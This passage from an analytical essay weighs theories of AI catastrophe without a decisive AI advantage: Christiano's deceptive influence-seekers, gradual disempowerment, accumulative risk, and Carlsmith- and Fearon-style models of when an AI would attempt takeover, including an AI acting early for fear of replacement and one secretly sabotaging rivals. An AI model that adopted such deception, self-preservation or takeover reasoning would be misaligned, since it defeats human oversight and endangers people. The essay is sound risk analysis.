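In Christiano's other story, some AIs do want influence. Developers search through many possible systems and deploy those that perform well in training, which gives a system that wants influence a reason to perform well. Developers therefore can't tell from good performance whether a system shares their goals or is waiting for an opportunity. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. They might be common, because many goals give an AI a reason to seek influence and few goals match what its designers intended. But developers modify their systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly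 the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to pretend.

Overseers can remove influence-seekers only if they can detect them. Once AIs can outthink human overseers, the overseers need help from AI assistants produced by the same kind of training. For years the influence-seekers make themselves useful. Occasionally one misbehaves early, as when an automated company takes money and disappears, and people respond. If they handle small incidents well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would provoke a larger response.

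Meanwhile, society becomes so dependent on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, influence-seekers have more to gain from taking control than from cooperating. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes the first failures, which worsen the disruption and cause more failures. The AIs don't need to agree beforehand, because the shock gives all of them an opportunity at the same time. These would be the correlated failures that Carlsmith's premise about power-seeking in aggregate requires. Humans might also lose control quietly, with generals giving an order one day and finding that the automated army ignores it.

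A commenter on the essay worried that readers would picture these futures without robot armies. The commenter argued that by then every effective army would consist of robots, so even a united humanity could not win. Christiano's AIs therefore need no advantage at the start, but they do end up dominant, including militarily.

### Fragile societies and a trigger

Both of Christiano's stories involve AIs that can outwit people. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh assumes much less in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), which contrasts two hypotheses about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that it happens through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until a triggering event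 causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where each emission seems minor but the cumulative effect may be irreversible.

Her method is systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance may start small, such as with a mistaken trade. It spreads when automated traders react, and it grows when each system builds on another's faulty output. If the network is close to a threshold, a small push can then change it abruptly, as when glass shatters under increasing pressure. Similar feedback can weaken a society slowly. For example, citizens resist surveillance, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken each time.

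Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the perfect storm MISTER. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and fake documents look just like real ones. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to restore order together, and governments are too busy at home to organise a global response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

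The AIs in this scenario must be capable enough to do serious damage, but humans need not have lost control of them. Much of the harm comes from criminals, companies and governments using AI as they intend. The accumulative hypothesis therefore assumes the least about AI, but much of the risk it describes comes from human misuse or bad policy, which does not raise the probability that *misaligned* AI causes a catastrophe.

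The scenario also gives a stronger reason to expect a collapse than to expect the collapse to be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a regional crisis can become a global emergency. Tight connections explain why a disaster would spread, but not why the survivors would never rebuild. COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere, and most recovered within a few years.

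### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less visible reason, which they consider more important, is that these institutions cannot function without people. An economy needs workers, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs people to believe it and pass it on. If AI can fill all these roles instead, institutions can thrive without serving people.

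Pay for labour has been about 60 per cent of US economic output for over a century, and most people can buy things like coffee because they are paid to work. Past machines took over specific tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move into other work. An AI that could do nearly all cognitive tasks would leave far less work for them to move into. Firms that kept humans in charge would lose business to firms that did not. Employers and students might also stop investing in skills that they expected AI to replace, which would hasten the replacement.

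Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In the relative case, people may live well on investments or government payments while AIs make a growing share of economic decisions. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AIs outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has depended on people too. Harmful ideologies can spread, but those that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with them. That limit would be weaker if AIs also created and spread ideas, because an ideology could then survive without human believers. Human culture might still be lively even if people lost influence. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have more ways than ever to make and share their art but are marginal within modern states.

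Finally, states depend on people for money and force. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so a government has to avoid antagonising them and the population they come from. Automated forces might remove this limit, and AI surveillance might allow a government to stop a protest before it began. The need for tax revenue limits governments in a similar way. Rentier states, for example, live on oil or other outside income and so depend less on their citizens.

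An example with invented figures shows how a change in a government's sources of revenue might weaken its citizens' bargaining power. A government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages. Citizens threaten a general strike unless it grants reforms that would cost it $15 billion. If the strike halved wages for a year, the government would lose $40 billion, so it saves money by granting the reforms. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work, and the government collects $190 billion from taxes on AI output and $10 billion from taxes on wages. The same strike would now cost it $5 billion, so it saves money by refusing the reforms.

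Schools lose their financial justification in the same way. Suppose an extra $1 billion for schools once raised wages enough to bring in $1.5 billion in tax. If that return shrinks in proportion to wage taxes, it falls to an eighth of its former size, or about $0.19 billion. The government is twice as rich and could easily afford both the schools and the reforms, but it no longer has a financial reason to pay for them.

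A state that doesn't rely on its people for revenue may still have other reasons to treat them well. Voters can remove its government, and its officials may care about the public. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, so revenue alone does not determine how a state treats its people. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs human workers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove all these forms of dependence together.

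The paper argues that a healthy institution may not correct a failing one, because institutions can also corrupt one another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to shape government policy and public attitudes, and firms that profit from AI could defend automation in the same way. A correction may also move the problem from one institution to another. If the government in the example pays $60 billion a year to people without jobs, they are no longer poor, but they now depend on a government that hardly depends on them. To hold it accountable, voters have to find out what it is doing and agree on a response, and by then AIs may be choosing much of what they read.

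In this theory, no AI has to want power or even disobey. Each can do what its owner asks, and the loss comes from all the requests together. The theories compare as follows:

| Theory | What AIs must be able to do | What AIs must want | Why correction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: measurable goals | Reach measurable targets better than people can, including by manipulation | To meet a flawed target | The AIs that make the repairs have flawed targets too |
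| Christiano: influence-seekers | Deceive human and automated overseers | Influence | The AIs behave well until society cannot recover |
| Kasirzadeh | Cause serious local harm, often in human hands | Nothing in particular | Many harms weaken several institutions at once |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Compete with people at almost all work | Nothing in particular | Institutions no longer need people |

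### Whether a capability premise comes back

The theory of gradual disempowerment assumes that machines will be more competitive than humans in almost every role in society. That is a strong claim about capability. If AIs outperformed people at nearly all work, they would be better engineers, strategists and negotiators, and they might well have a decisive advantage if they all acted together. A critic could therefore suspect that the theory implicitly assumes a decisive capability advantage.

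But outcompeting workers is much easier than defeating humanity. A firm may replace an accountant with an AI that does acceptable work for less money, even if the accountant is better at the job. The AIs can belong to thousands of rival owners and never act together. This replacement can also start before any AI is competitive by itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants.

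However, the AIs must be competitive at a very wide range of work. If they did 90 per cent of all jobs but power stations still needed human engineers, a strike by those engineers could stop the country. The engineers would have less leverage if millions of unemployed people could replace them. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise, then collapse before automation is complete, so most people could lose their bargaining power while the economy still needed a few of them. Policing and war matter most, because people who had lost every other job but still made up the army could take back control by force.

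So these theories do need a capability premise, though a weaker one than the original. It can be true even if no AI or group of AIs could have defeated humanity when the process began.

### If AI stops improving

The two-premise argument of Cappelen and colleagues starts from extremely powerful AI. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe four ways this could happen:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
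- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the AIs that would destroy humanity.

Each of these is a layer of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each had a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones had failed, the probability of destruction would be 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent.

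The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh replies in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that a technical plateau protects people only from decisive risks. Even if AI stopped improving, firms and governments could keep installing existing systems more widely, and society could keep getting more fragile. Vredenburgh compares this with the financial crisis of 2008. For decades deregulation let banks hold less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure was serious enough to bring stricter rules. The banks seemed robust until their reserves fell below a tipping point. If AI weakens society in this way, no early accident may occur to persuade people to ban it.

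In a response to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that their model already covers such cases. On their definition, if fairly weak AIs drove humanity extinct over several hundred years, there was no technical plateau, because the AIs had turned out to be powerful enough. This makes the model consistent, but it also makes a technical plateau much harder to recognise. If AI stopped improving at the level of a competent office worker, nobody could say whether this was a technical plateau without knowing what millions of such systems would do to society over centuries. A halt in progress would therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than it first appears.

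Vredenburgh also doubts that cautious regulation would help. Under the precautionary principle, decision-makers should avoid policies that carry a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. Each new use of AI adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so a regulator who considers them one at a time may approve them all. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is likely in politics, but argue that an ideal regulator would consider that each year of development makes the next harder to stop, and would impose a ban when the total risk became too high.

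### Would people notice and reverse the change?

The simplest objection is that people losing their jobs and political influence would fight back. Jedlička cites English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters who have gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier protesters did. Jedlička also expects people whose income depends on AI to form a rival bloc and defend it, which might lead to open conflict. He thinks a uniform loss of influence across the world is unlikely because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

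Protest has rarely stopped automation for good. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in some area, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under an old law inspired by such worries. Unrest also tends to stay within one country. If Europe banned AI development, the United States and China could continue and pull ahead. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could then be those where people have the least influence.

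This reply shows that cautious countries might become relatively poor, but not that their people would lose control of them. Many small countries today govern themselves next to neighbours with far larger economies. For disempowerment to be global, the automated countries would also have to conquer the others, buy up their resources or make them dependent.

People might also notice their loss of influence too late. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain why slow harms are hard to see. There may be no single event to attract attention, the harm usually has other possible causes, and researchers have to decide what to measure and for how long. If wages, the most familiar economic measure, rise before they collapse, people will be reassured just when they should be worried. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military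 AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces, too, might not notice small losses of control until humans had already given up their authority. It proposes research on detection, starting with a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, which the field still lacks.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people might discover their loss of influence too late to do anything about it. In its account, public outrage makes human deliberation look inefficient, so institutions delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge it, and the loss of influence becomes irreversible while they can still vote. The early steps are plausible, but the last is doubtful. People who have lost a skill can often relearn it, unless the AIs or their owners prevent them.

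### Would advisers, owners or rival AIs protect people?

If AI makes the world too complicated for people to follow, they could use AI advisers to explain it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with the competition. A good adviser could have told Christiano's investors that their other advisers were deceiving them.

Several recent papers suggest this is harder than it sounds. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally models an AI that can only give advice. Its influence grows as the user stops second-guessing it, and the advice itself affects how quickly that happens. So the amount of harm a single answer could do will change with use, even if developers check before release that it is small. *The Veto Variable* (2026), also a formal paper, treats the human power to override an AI as a disadvantage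 to the AI whatever its goal. It argues that even an AI with a correctly specified goal of promoting human welfare would have little reason to avoid capturing that power. An AI adviser could therefore aim to promote people's welfare and still take control away from them.

Even a perfectly loyal adviser would solve only part of the problem. If a manager asks whether to replace the staff with AI, the adviser may have to answer honestly that the firm will go bankrupt otherwise. Firms or countries would need binding agreements with one another to escape this competition. AI delegates might help negotiate these agreements, but a delegate has little to bargain with if its client has no property and nobody needs the client's work.

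A related hope is that people would keep legal control, because they would still own the companies and elect the governments even if AIs did all the work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that ownership does not guarantee power in times of rapid growth, and they cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. But the entrepreneurs were human too, so the example shows that owners of old forms of wealth can lose their position, not that humans as a whole can. If a few thousand people kept real control of the AI companies, nearly everyone else might be powerless, but humans would still be in charge. For AIs to end up in charge, the owners would have to lose control too, perhaps because they could no longer understand or check what their companies do.

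The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that humans will gradually lose influence to AI. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, he asks when humans were ever in control. Because people can copy advanced AI models cheaply, he expects AI to be decentralised, with many human owners. His main argument is that societies hardly ever unite against an individual, except an extreme criminal, even though the individual would have almost no bargaining power if they did. He likewise sees no reason to expect AIs to collude against humans, especially across rival countries, and thinks "checks and balances forever" is far more likely.

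This is a good objection to any theory in which AIs must coordinate a takeover, but it is less effective against gradual disempowerment, which involves no collusion. Ten thousand firms can each replace their workers to save money without agreeing to do so. The lone individual in Cowen's argument also lives in a society that needs people in general, so laws that protect people in general protect that individual too. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if that need disappeared. Cowen's question about control is harder to answer. If people have never steered civilisation, they have less to lose than the word "disempowerment" implies. The best reply is that even institutions nobody controlled had to keep people alive and reasonably productive, and that this protection is worth keeping.

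### Why the loss would have to be permanent

Even if all these objections fail, the theories show only that people might lose a great deal of influence, whereas an existential catastrophe requires that they never get it back. Sienicki and Sienicki score people's present influence from 0 to 1 and separately estimate the probability of permanent loss. A society could have very little influence today and still have a good chance of recovering it. They also note that depending on AI does not by itself amount to disempowerment.

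Whether a gradual loss of human influence is likely to be permanent depends on how the chance of recovery changes over time. Suppose people have a 2 per cent chance of regaining control each year. If that chance stays the same and the years are independent, the probability that they are still powerless after a century is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent, and after two centuries it is about 2 per cent. If the annual chance instead halves every decade, the probability that they never regain control is about 67 per cent. A theory of gradual loss therefore has to show that recovery quickly becomes harder.

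Christiano's second story clearly explains why people couldn't reverse their loss of influence, because it ends with AIs that want to keep their own influence and are too sophisticated for people to remove. Gradual disempowerment explains this less well. If AIs still do what their owners and governments ask, people could reverse the change by agreeing to ask for something else. If the AIs would refuse, then at least some of them are misaligned and power-seeking, and the theory needs the assumption it was supposed to do without.

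Defenders could answer that obedient AIs would not be enough for humanity to regain its influence, because people might never agree to take it back. A government whose automated police obey it perfectly has little reason to give up power. People might also depend on AI for food, medicine and electricity, so that any country that withdrew quickly would suffer terribly. These are serious obstacles, but people have overcome similar ones. Governments have fallen when their elites quarrelled, and countries have gradually replaced essential technologies. The loss of influence would be permanent only if people failed to use every such opportunity to reverse it, for as long as humanity lasts.

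### If people accept the change

In the classical argument, an AI takes power that people wanted to keep. When the change is gradual, people may choose each step and be glad of it. For example, a patient may prefer an AI doctor because it makes fewer mistakes, and a town may elect a mayor who promises to let AI run the buses. If life becomes longer, safer and more interesting, some people will see the result as progress.

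People can agree to each step without agreeing to the outcome. The patient chose a doctor but never decided whether humans should understand medicine. People can also consent because someone has manipulated them, as Christiano's investors do, and nobody can consent on behalf of all later generations. But not every accepted loss is a catastrophe, since someone who voted for the change after a fair debate, and could still vote against it, has lost very little.

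The answer also depends on what makes an outcome catastrophic. Kulveit and colleagues hold that losing the ability to direct economic resources would be an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards did not fall. This assumes that steering the future is very valuable in itself, and someone who cares mainly about welfare may disagree. Christiano, in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, said he thinks in terms of the expected fraction of humanity's potential lost, with no sharp line between drastic and moderate losses. He guessed that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. On such a scale, a comfortable but powerless future could count as a partial loss, but this would not support a claim about extinction or anything comparable.

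Kulveit and colleagues also argue that disempowerment could become absolute, so that people could no longer afford food or land and might die out. Hardly anyone would call that progress or consent to it, and hunger and eviction are much easier to notice than a slow loss of influence and much more likely to cause a revolt. The revolt would fail only if people had already lost the means to resist during the comfortable years, when they still had good reason to think the change was going well.

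## Models of choice: would an AI without assured victory seek power?

An AI that wants power may still decide not to try for it, because the attempt might fail. In the classical argument, a decisive advantage therefore supports both premise 4, which requires a takeover to succeed, and premise 3, the claim that the AI will seek power. The advantage removes most reasons for caution, though it can't make an AI want power. An AI that is certain to win loses little by trying, so even a slight preference for ruling the world could be enough. Without that certainty, it has to weigh the attempt against what it would get by cooperating.

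### The decision threshold

Suppose that an AI assigns a number to each outcome: W for winning power, F for trying and failing, and C for cooperating. If an attempt would succeed with probability p, its expected value is pW + (1 − p)F. An AI that maximises expected value tries only if this is greater than C, which means that

p > (C − F) / (W − F).

W is the value of what the AI expects to have after a successful takeover, minus whatever it dislikes about getting there. F is usually the value of being shut down or retrained. C is the value of its best option that doesn't involve taking power, such as continuing to work for its developers.

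Suppose the AI values success (W) at 100 and failure (F) at 0. If it values cooperation (C) at 20, it tries to take power only if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If C is 60, the chance must be above 60 per cent. An AI with a 40 per cent chance would try in the first case and cooperate in the second, although it is equally capable and values power equally in both. If success is certain, F no longer matters and the AI tries whenever W is greater than C, even if C is 99.

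### What easy takeover does for the classical argument

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, sorts the conditions for a rational takeover attempt into three categories. The first concerns planning: the AI has to make plans, act on them consistently, and include takeover among the options it considers. The second concerns goals. The AI must care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be of use. If it only wants to deliver coffee within five minutes, a takeover that lasts a month is no help. The third category is incentives, which Carlsmith divides into five factors that fit the model above:

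| Factor | Meaning | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-takeover satisfaction | How much the AI values its best peaceful option | Raises C |
| Ambition | How much it values the world after a successful takeover | Raises W |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing | Lowers W |
| Success probability | How likely it thinks it is to succeed | Sets p |
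| Failed-takeover aversion | How much it dislikes trying and failing | Lowers F |

Carlsmith argues that classic analyses, such as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, could ignore most of these factors because they assumed that the AI could take over very easily and by many routes. If success is nearly certain, the AI's fear of failure hardly matters. If there are many routes, an AI that is inhibited against killing can probably find one that involves no killing, or nothing it counts as killing. And if the AI gives up almost nothing by taking over, very little ambition is enough to motivate it.

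One of Bostrom's examples depends heavily on the assumption of assured victory. An AI tasked with making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose the AI is already 99.9 per cent sure that the paperclip exists, so that C is 99.9, and that a successful takeover would raise this to 100 while a failed one would destroy the paperclip. The AI should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99.9 per cent. As Carlsmith points out, even a 1 per cent risk of losing the paperclip makes the plan unattractive.

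When takeover is harder, the details of the AI's motives start to matter. An AI might be able to conquer only a ruined world and might not want to rule it, just as someone might gladly accept a peaceful kingdom as a gift but not want to rule it after a nuclear war. If only a few routes to takeover are open, developers also have a better chance of giving the AI an inhibition that rules out all of them. Carlsmith thinks fairly imprecise training might be enough for this in some cases.

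Allies improve an AI's chances but reduce what it gains by winning. If five AIs with different goals took over together and shared the world equally, each might value its share at 20, compared with 100 for sole control. An AI that could get 20 by cooperating with humans would have no reason to join the takeover, even if success were certain. This weakens any version of the argument in which several AIs must combine because none could win alone. But Carlsmith is still less optimistic about preventing such coalitions than about preventing a single AI from gaining a decisive advantage.

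The formal literature on power-seeking doesn't show that AIs would want power strongly enough to seek it without assured victory. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) argues that the leading theorems give inadequate support to the claim that AIs would go as far as permanently disempowering humanity. At best, a proof that an AI has some incentive to take power shows that W is greater than C. That is enough if the AI is sure to win, but with a 40 per cent chance of winning and F at 0, W would have to be more than two and a half times C.

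One reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that C would be close to zero, because the AI's values would have almost nothing in common with human ones. If C is 1, the AI needs only slightly more than a 1 per cent chance of success. The reply may be right, but it adds a claim about how badly alignment fails. A slightly misaligned AI may be dangerous if it has a decisive advantage, but an AI without one has to be so misaligned that it finds cooperation nearly worthless.

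The threshold can be easier to meet for smaller gains. Suppose an AI can try to take some extra computing power, which would raise its position from 20 to 22 if it succeeded and reduce it to 10 if it failed. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above (20 − 10) / (22 − 10), or about 83 per cent. A small theft may well have a 90 per cent chance of success when a takeover has only a 10 per cent chance. The same AI would then take the computing power but not attempt a takeover. Carlsmith notes that a takeover may begin with an AI that at first wants only a little more freedom or a better chance of survival.

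### Why a weak AI might act early

The threshold assumes that the AI can keep cooperating for as long as it likes. But in the "wars of the desperate AIs" that Sotala describes, each AI fears that a rival will overtake it. Whether it should act at once then depends on how its odds of success would change if it waited.

For example, suppose an AI would have a 10 per cent chance of success if it acted now and a 50 per cent chance if it acted after another year of preparation. There is only a 15 per cent chance that it will still be able to act by then, because a rival may have taken over or its developers may have replaced it. Its overall chance if it waits is 0.15 × 0.50, or 7.5 per cent, so it does better to act now. It would wait only if its chance of still being able to act were above 20 per cent.

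This calculation compares acting now only with acting later. If W is 100 and F is 0, acting now has an expected value of 10, so an AI that could count on 20 from lasting cooperation would not act at either time. An AI would therefore act early only if it feared being overtaken and also expected little from cooperating with humans. These conditions go together if its main fear is that its developers will replace it, because replacement would also end the cooperation.

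Even a small concession could change the decision. If the AI expected an outcome worth 3 after losing its chance to act, waiting would be worth 7.5 + 0.85 × 3, or 10.05, slightly more than acting now. But the concession would have to exclude AIs that rebel and fail. Otherwise F would rise too, and an attempt would become less risky.

Sotala's argument explains failed attempts much better than lasting disempowerment. The AI in the example estimates that it will fail nine times out of ten. The true failure rate may be higher, because an AI that overestimates its strength is more likely to try. A failed attempt could still kill millions of people, so the argument supports Sotala's weaker conclusion about catastrophes short of complete domination.

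However, many attempts could together make a success likely, even if each one would probably fail. If ten AIs each had an independent 10 per cent chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. But people would probably respond to the first attack by shutting down similar systems and strengthening their defences. If every failure halved the next AI's chance, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, even an endless series of attempts would have only about a 19 per cent chance of producing a success. Failures could also make the next attempt easier, if they destroyed defences faster than people rebuilt them. Early action would lead to permanent disempowerment only if the damage from failed attempts weakened people's defences more than the lessons from them helped people improve those defences.

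### The case for compromise and trade

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objects that an AI might have no good reason to take over the world even if it could. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he argues that an AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, then sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. He argues that war is wasteful and risky by comparison, and that other AIs would have reason to fight back if it disrupted their plans. He also expects future wars to be between mixed coalitions of humans and AIs, rather than between humans and a united group of AIs.

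His argument is stronger if extra resources matter less to an AI the more it already has. Suppose the value it places on a share of the world's resources is proportional to the square root of that share. A quarter of the resources is then worth half as much to it as all of them. If F is 0, an AI that could earn a quarter through trade would prefer to fight for everything only if its chance of winning were above 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for an AI that valued every unit equally.

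Economists and political scientists have studied the same choice in conflicts between states. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives an example in which two players have to divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if the first side would win with probability p, and war would cost the first and second sides a and b as fractions of the total, both prefer any peaceful agreement that gives the first side a share between p − a and p + b. Such a range always exists if war is costly, the players are not risk-seeking, and they can divide what they are fighting over.

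Such a bargain could avoid a violent takeover and still leave humans with little influence. If an AI had a 95 per cent chance of winning a war, and war would cost each side 2 per cent of the total, the AI would accept any share above 93 per cent. Humans, who could expect 3 per cent from a war, would keep between 3 and 7 per cent. That might be plenty to live on in a very rich world, but people would control hardly any of it.

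### Why bargains might fail

Fearon asks why wars happen if there is always a bargain that both sides prefer. Part of his answer is that each side knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. If both players in his example are sure that they would win, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake without revealing how it planned to win. Humans and AIs could have the same difficulty, because an AI that demonstrated how dangerous it was would give people a good reason to shut it down.

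The other part of Fearon's answer is that the two sides may be unable to commit to an agreement. He describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead gunslinger can't punish the one who broke the agreement.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. They consider moderately powerful AIs, which have some chance against humanity but could also lose. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they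 had kept the peace.

In this model, an attack by humans can be as ordinary as shutting down or retraining an AI. Companies own their AI systems, and a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AI can't own property or enforce a contract, and its owner can take whatever it earns. Threats of punishment would not deter it, because it already expects the worst outcome. In the threshold model, this means C is almost as low as F.

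Salib and Goldstein therefore give an AI without assured victory the motive that Carlsmith found missing from the classic argument. But their result depends on the payoffs they chose, including the assumption that attacking is much better than defending. They acknowledge that other models are possible. For example, if the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent were only 2,500, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected the other to stay peaceful.

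Their remedy is to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it, but courts could enforce small exchanges, such as computing time for a new vaccine. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001, slightly more than a surprise attack. Repeated dealings don't keep the peace between the gunslingers, but trade does in the model, because a living trading partner eventually becomes worth more than everything an attacker could seize.

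This works only if both sides expect the trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives less weight to later gains, and suggest that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But suppose each exchange carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of being the last, perhaps because the developers replace the AI. The two sides can then expect about 1,000 exchanges, worth 3,000 in total, so an attack worth 5,000 remains more attractive however long the arrangement could last in principle. More valuable exchanges would solve the problem, so this example doesn't refute the proposal. Even in the original model, each side should attack if it expects the other to.

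Humans would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could still have something to sell even if AIs were better at every task, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI could spend an hour either repairing a server or doing research worth $1,000. If a human can do the repair for $50, the AI gains by paying the human. The gain disappears if the energy or land that keeps the human alive is worth more to the AI than the repair. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI strong enough to win with almost no losses might have no reason to trade, and that an AI could use its new rights to become that strong. They propose legal limits on how AIs increase their power, and investment in human defences.

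The last problem is that the balance of power may shift. Suppose humans and an AI have 100 units of resources to divide this year and another 100 next year. Each side would lose 10 units in a war, and the winner would take everything from then on. Humans would have an 80 per cent chance of winning this year, but only a 20 per cent chance next year. If the two sides fight this year, humans can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 units over the two years, and the AI can expect 30. Both would do better with an agreement that gave humans 80 units a year and the AI 20.

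The AI can't be trusted to keep that agreement. Next year it could expect 70 units from a war, so it would demand at least that much and leave humans with no more than 30. Even if the AI gave humans all 100 units this year, they would have at most 130 in total, less than the 150 they can expect from fighting now. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds that all three kinds of commitment problem Fearon describes share this mechanism, in which a large, rapid shift in power can make bargaining break down.

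In this example humans are the side in decline, so they have the reason to strike first. An individual AI may also be in decline if its developers are building a more capable successor, and the early action that Sotala describes is then a form of preventive war. A slower shift in power would make agreements easier to keep, which is another way a gradual takeoff might help.

Fighting is therefore often a poor choice for an AI that might lose, provided that humans offer it something better and it expects them to keep their word. Whether these conditions hold depends largely on law and policy. Salib and Goldstein favour offering terms early, while AIs are still weak, because humans would then be giving something up, which would make their promise more credible.

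### Which versions of the argument need a motive

The version of the argument in which many misaligned systems together disempower humanity requires AIs that want power, though not necessarily to rule the world. Each could make small gains at good odds, as in the computing example. But these gains have to add up to something humans can't reverse. If that takes open conflict at some point, the AIs will face the higher threshold then.

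Allying with humans could raise an AI's chance of success, but human allies, like AI allies, would want a share of the gains. At least one side of such a coalition would have to want power. If only the humans did and the AI merely obeyed them, the outcome would be a human seizure of power, unless the humans later lost control.

Weakening humanity can change several terms at once. Suppose a war between states raises an AI's chance of success from 10 to 40 per cent but destroys enough to lower W from 100 to 60. If C stays at 20 and F at 0, the threshold rises from 20 to about 33 per cent. The AI's chance of success now exceeds the threshold, so it has reason to attempt a takeover. Kasirzadeh's theory of accumulating disruptions doesn't require an AI to have such a reason, because it allows society to collapse without any AI attempting a takeover.

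Gradual loss of influence depends least on what AIs want. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, firms and governments hand over work because they benefit from it, and no AI has to decide whether to attempt a takeover. The AIs' motives matter only if people later try to take back control and the AIs resist, and by then the AIs may be very likely to succeed. Barnett concedes that his argument does not cover such a peaceful and lawful transfer. In another commenter's extreme example, AIs win permission through legal lobbying to build self-replicating factories across the sea floor, and the waste heat boils the oceans. Those AIs would need political influence, but they could kill nearly everyone without wanting to rule.

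## Historical cases: human allies and weakened opponents

An AI too weak to take over the world by itself might do so with human help, or might wait until humanity is too weakened to resist. Each possibility leads to a version of the argument for catastrophe in which the AI doesn't start with a decisive advantage.

In the coalition version, the AI gains power alongside people who supply what it lacks, such as labour, legal standing or armed force. Carlsmith's 2021 report suggests that an AI might pay, persuade, threaten or make promises to people, and might back particular politicians, companies, dictators or terrorists. Sotala imagines a partnership that begins as ordinary business, with Google letting an AI adviser guide its strategy and growing more powerful as a result. The adviser prompts Google to take increasingly questionable actions and writes code that secretly sabotages rival AI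 projects. Google ends up dominating the world, and the AI controls Google without ever having left its official confinement.

In the weakened-humanity version, the AI needs an advantage only over a humanity already damaged by war, disease, failing institutions or earlier AI accidents. The damage might come from what Sotala calls "global turbulence" or, as Carlsmith suggests, from other misaligned AIs. Unlike Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, this version ends with AIs taking power.

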